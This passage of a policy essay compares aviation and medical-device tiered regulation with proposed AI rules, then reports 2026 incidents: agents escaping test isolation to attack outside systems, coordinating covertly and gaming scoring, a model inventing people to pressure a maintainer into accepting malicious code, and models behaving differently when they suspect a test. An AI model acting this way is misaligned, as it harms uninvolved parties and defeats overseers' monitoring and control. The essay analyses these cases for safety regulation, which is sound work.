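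The nearest thing to a light tier for the models themselves is the exemption for development before release. A developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess risks throughout development. But the exemption doesn't require an agreed test plan or an exit report, and it doesn't cap the scale of the experiment. A Utah company needs an official's permission to let software choose an acne cream, while a lab can test a frontier model's hacking ability inside its own network without permission, even though the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of that kind.

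## Where the aviation comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Aviation rules and AI certification schemes are most alike in how they affect companies. They differ most in who can be hurt when an experiment goes wrong. A home-built airplane mainly endangers the people inside it, while a frontier model can harm people who have never used it.

### The cases side by side

| Scheme | What decides the tier | Who checks | Who bears the harm | How tests are contained | How a product moves up |
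|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-certificated small airplane | Seats and speed | The FAA, before sale | Mostly people on board | Test pilots fly it before customers do | Maker seeks approval under the airliner rules |
| Light-sport aircraft | Seats, stalling speed and use | The maker, with some FAA audits | Mostly people on board | Maker's own tests | Maker applies for a type certificate |
| Amateur-built aircraft | Who built it, and why | One FAA inspection | Mostly people on board | Restricted area, usually a solo pilot | Builder signs the logbook to end testing |
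| Frontier license (proposed) | The model's abilities or computing power | A government agency | Possibly anyone | Developer shows it can contain the model | Agency grants the next permission |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Computing power, revenue and spending | Auditors, and IVOs for the largest firms | Possibly anyone | Developer's own safety framework | Developer grows past a threshold |
| Utah sandbox | Which rule the company asks to relax | State officials and clinicians | Mostly patients who take part | Caps on users, physician review | Officials approve the next stage |
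| EU development exemption | Whether the model is on the market | Nobody in advance | Possibly anyone | Developer's own precautions | Release brings the full duties |

The aviation evidence is a reasonable guide to how rules affect competition in AI, because fixed approval costs, thresholds and understaffed regulators put much the same pressures on airplane and software makers. The effects may differ in size, though, because a frontier developer spends far more on training than most airplane start-ups could raise.

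The aviation comparison works better for AI applications than for frontier models. Utah's pilot programs for AI prescribing resemble Phase I flight testing because a mistake mainly harms participants. Frontier models differ from experimental aircraft in who gets hurt, how well tests stay contained, what anyone can measure, and whether a mistake can be undone.

### Harm to people who took no part

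Amateur-built aircraft seem to kill few people on the ground, though there appears to be no published count. In 2011, the NTSB recorded 54 fatal accidents involving amateur-built aircraft, which killed an average of 1.2 people on board. Bystanders do sometimes get hurt. In January 2025, an amateur-built RV-10 hit a warehouse in Fullerton, California, killing both people on board and injuring 19 others.

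In the worst recent case, a modified P-51 fighter crashed beside the spectators at the Reno air races in September 2011, killing the pilot and ten people on the ground. It flew under the experimental category for exhibition and racing, not the one for amateur-built aircraft, and investigators listed untested modifications among the contributing factors. The light tier protects bystanders largely by keeping experimental aircraft away from crowds, but air races fly them near spectators.

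Amateur-built aircraft have done far more measurable harm than the frontier-model incidents of 2026, in which no one is known to have died. But nearly all of the harm from aircraft fell on people who chose to fly. The outsiders whom AI models attacked had not agreed to be involved, and most could not have known that a test was under way.

The worst plausible outcome is also much larger for AI than for homebuilt aircraft. Fifty deaths, roughly where the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe begins, would be about 40 times the toll of an average fatal homebuilt accident. Frequent small accidents let regulators estimate a reliable accident rate within a year or two, but rare large ones do not. A five-year record with no catastrophe would be almost no evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same each year, it could still be as high as 45 percent a year at the usual 95 percent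 confidence level, because the chance of five years without one would then be 0.55^5, or about 5 percent.

This doesn't justify strict rules for every AI experiment. A small model on a student's laptop exposes nobody to risk, and most software reaches the public without any certification. The strictness of the rules should depend on how much damage a model could do and what it can reach. A developer's revenue is a poor guide to either.

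### Tests that reached outside systems

Nothing physically keeps a Phase I airplane inside its test area. The limits work because a human pilot obeys them, has a strong personal interest in a safe flight and must land when the fuel runs low. AI developers now test agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own. An agent with a network connection can reach systems anywhere in the world, and the agent itself may break the limits.

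OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments were involved. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it.

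The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different failure later that month. To find out what the models could do, it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the behavior had begun three days earlier.

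AISI had an earlier, milder warning. A setup error had made a test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI described that case on July 21, a week before it discovered the larger incident.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In one case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful code that a model had put online. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations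 that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Aviation differs in this respect because a plane crash is very unlikely to go unnoticed for three months.

### Faulty walls or faulty models

In July, Anthropic leaned toward blaming the test setup, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognized a real target. If the setup were the only fault, better isolation would solve most of the problem. A month later, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models, which had explained away signs that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that this behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model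 to carry out a cyberattack.

AISI's experiments give more reason for concern. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions outside hacking tests, including models getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

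One likely cause lies in training, well before release. A model earns rewards for completing tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 percent of its training tasks. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. Anthropic doesn't claim that flawed tasks are the only cause, but the result suggests that a regulator could learn something useful by inspecting how a developer trains its models, much as the FAA approves an airplane maker's production process as well as its design.

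### What the testers changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the test and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest tests into stronger isolation. Outside testers must now agree to keep tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and watch the model continuously. They must also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("you do not have internet access"), because if someone has left a connection open, the statement is false but the instruction is still clear.

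AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring for the company's own agents, backed by human responders.

These measures bring AI testing closer to Phase I, but the tight isolation that protects outsiders also makes the results less realistic. Aviation largely avoids this problem because air over a desert behaves much like air over a city. Testing a model without an internet connection may not reveal what it could do with one, which is why AISI had left the connection open.

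Aviation also has a better system for learning from failures. Congress requires the NTSB, which is independent of manufacturers and the FAA, to investigate accidents. OpenAI, by contrast, invited its investigators and could redact parts of their report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so six days was probably too short to establish why the agents acted as they did, though it was long enough to describe their actions.

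### Counting incidents without a measure of exposure

An accident rate needs a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as flight hours. Aviation's figures for flight hours and fleet size are flawed, but researchers agree on what they are trying to measure, so they can estimate how much an error would change the rate.

AI has no such agreement, and the 2026 incidents show how much this matters. Anthropic found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, a rate more than 1,900 times as high. That ratio doesn't measure relative danger, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, used a different mix of models and counted a wider range of actions, while Anthropic's total covered many kinds of test in which a model might have gone online. A run is also a poor unit because runs can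 differ in length. If AISI's runs had lasted ten times as long as Anthropic's on average, its rate per hour would have been about 190 times as high.

Incidents are no easier to count. AISI's case could count as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate events. Mythos 5 acted without authorization in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3 percent). This suggests a real difference between the models under those conditions, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Two homebuilt aircraft crashes in the same week are rarely related, whereas agents running the same model share its faults and can also help one another.

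A better measure might be the number of unauthorized actions per 1,000 hours that agents spend with access to outside systems. Developers would have to agree on what counts as unauthorized and let someone else check their logs. Even then, the rate would exclude intrusions that nobody detected.

To decide which tier a model belongs in, regulators also need to measure its ability. An airplane's stalling speed at a given weight is a physical property that any competent test pilot can measure, but a model's score depends on how the tester runs the model. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power during a test changed their measured ability. It also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score may partly reflect skill at exploiting the test. A model near a threshold could fall into either tier, depending on how much computing power the tester allows and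 how carefully the tester looks for cheating.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it reasons that it is being tested, whereas a wing stalls at the same speed whether or not an inspector is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

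A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic's audits used a stricter measure, based on signals inside the model as well as its written reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

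That missing information could greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose a model passes all 100 tests it is given, but awareness of testing shaped its choices in 43 of them. If it would have behaved just as well outside a test, its true failure rate might be close to zero. If all 43 passes depended on that awareness, the rate would be 43 percent. The true rate probably lies between these extremes, but the test results alone can't show where.

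The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked partly because it reasoned that its targets weren't real, so it might behave better with a person it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to still treat harmful behavior as important evidence. This is sensible because Mythos 5 had made the same mistake during the original incident, when the maintainer was a real person.

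Monitoring models in ordinary use would avoid some of these problems, as accident records do for aircraft that have finished testing, but it too is getting harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A light tier that relies on monitoring after release would therefore give less safety assurance each year unless monitoring methods improve.

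### Released weights and short product cycles

The FAA can enforce an order to fix a dangerous aircraft because its registry lists most of the owners. Nobody has such a list for a model whose weights are public, so no order can recall every copy. This also means an open release can't end on a set date the way a license or a sandbox can.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If open developers keep up this pace, restricting only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

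Users can also change an open model after its release. AISI tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models as a safeguard. It worked, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training by a user. A regulator might therefore place a model in a low tier and later find that someone has made it more dangerous. Aviation rules address the same problem by letting a homebuilt airplane's permission for normal flight last indefinitely only if nobody makes a major modification. Regulators can enforce this because the airplane has a registered owner and needs an inspection every year, whereas copies of a model have no registered owners or required inspections.

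One possible remedy is to offer a new model only through the developer's own servers for a trial period before publishing its weights. This would be the closest thing to Phase I for open models, but it would make their developers less competitive. A six-month trial would lengthen a lag of four to seven months to 10 to 13 months, and it would also hold back start-ups that build on open models.

Another difficulty is that closed models change quickly. Mythos 5 was on the market in June 2026 and had two successors by mid-November. At that pace, a model that spent 21 months in review, as Tecnam's P-Mentor trainer did, would be about eight versions out of date by the end.

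AI companies replace models too quickly to rely on an old approval for decades, so one cause of entrenchment in aviation is weaker in AI. But fast replacement also makes a safety record go out of date sooner. The newest Claude model in Anthropic's July incidents behaved better than the older ones, while AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Regulators therefore can't assume that a new version is as safe as the last. If they treat each version as a minor update, they risk repeating the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX, but if they review each one from the beginning, they will always be behind the latest release.

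### What medical devices add

Most of the aviation evidence compares categories that differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rules. Research on medical devices is a better test of how tiers affect competition and safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices usually need clearance, which the maker gets by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

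The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lighter class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers compares types that moved with similar types that did not, before and after the change. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference in how they changed measures the effect of the lighter rules. After a move, more firms entered the market, and the number and quality of new technologies rose. The gains were especially large among small and inexperienced firms. Prices fell for medical procedures that used the devices.

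Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths or serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types the rate of harm fell. He thinks this happened because lighter regulation exposed makers to more lawsuits, which gave them a stronger reason to build safe products. His explanation fits the history of the Beech Bonanza's tail, and it suggests that a light tier for AI would be safer if developers in it remained fully liable for the harm they cause.

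These are the strongest results in favor of lighter tiers. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and presumably picked those it had come to regard as safe. The results therefore support relaxing rules for products with a long record, and are much weaker evidence for starting new and poorly understood products in a light tier. Hospitals and manufacturers also fail to report many injuries, so a small increase in harm could have gone unnoticed.

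Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examines the strict tier by comparing the first company to win approval for a new kind of high-risk device with the companies that followed. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that the delay cost at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they had the least money to cover a delay.

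Approval times for medical devices depended little on how novel the technology was, but they fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the pioneers' delay therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Approval times under the FAA's rewritten Part 23 also fell after the agency explained its new procedure. A frontier AI license with no published tests would leave every applicant with the uncertainty that pioneers face.

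Stern's comparison is weaker than Rogers's because pioneers may differ from followers in ways the data don't capture. It also covers only devices that eventually won approval, so it misses companies that gave up. Neither study can show whether a lighter tier would be safe for frontier models, because a faulty medical device usually injures only the patient using it, while a faulty frontier model could harm many other people.
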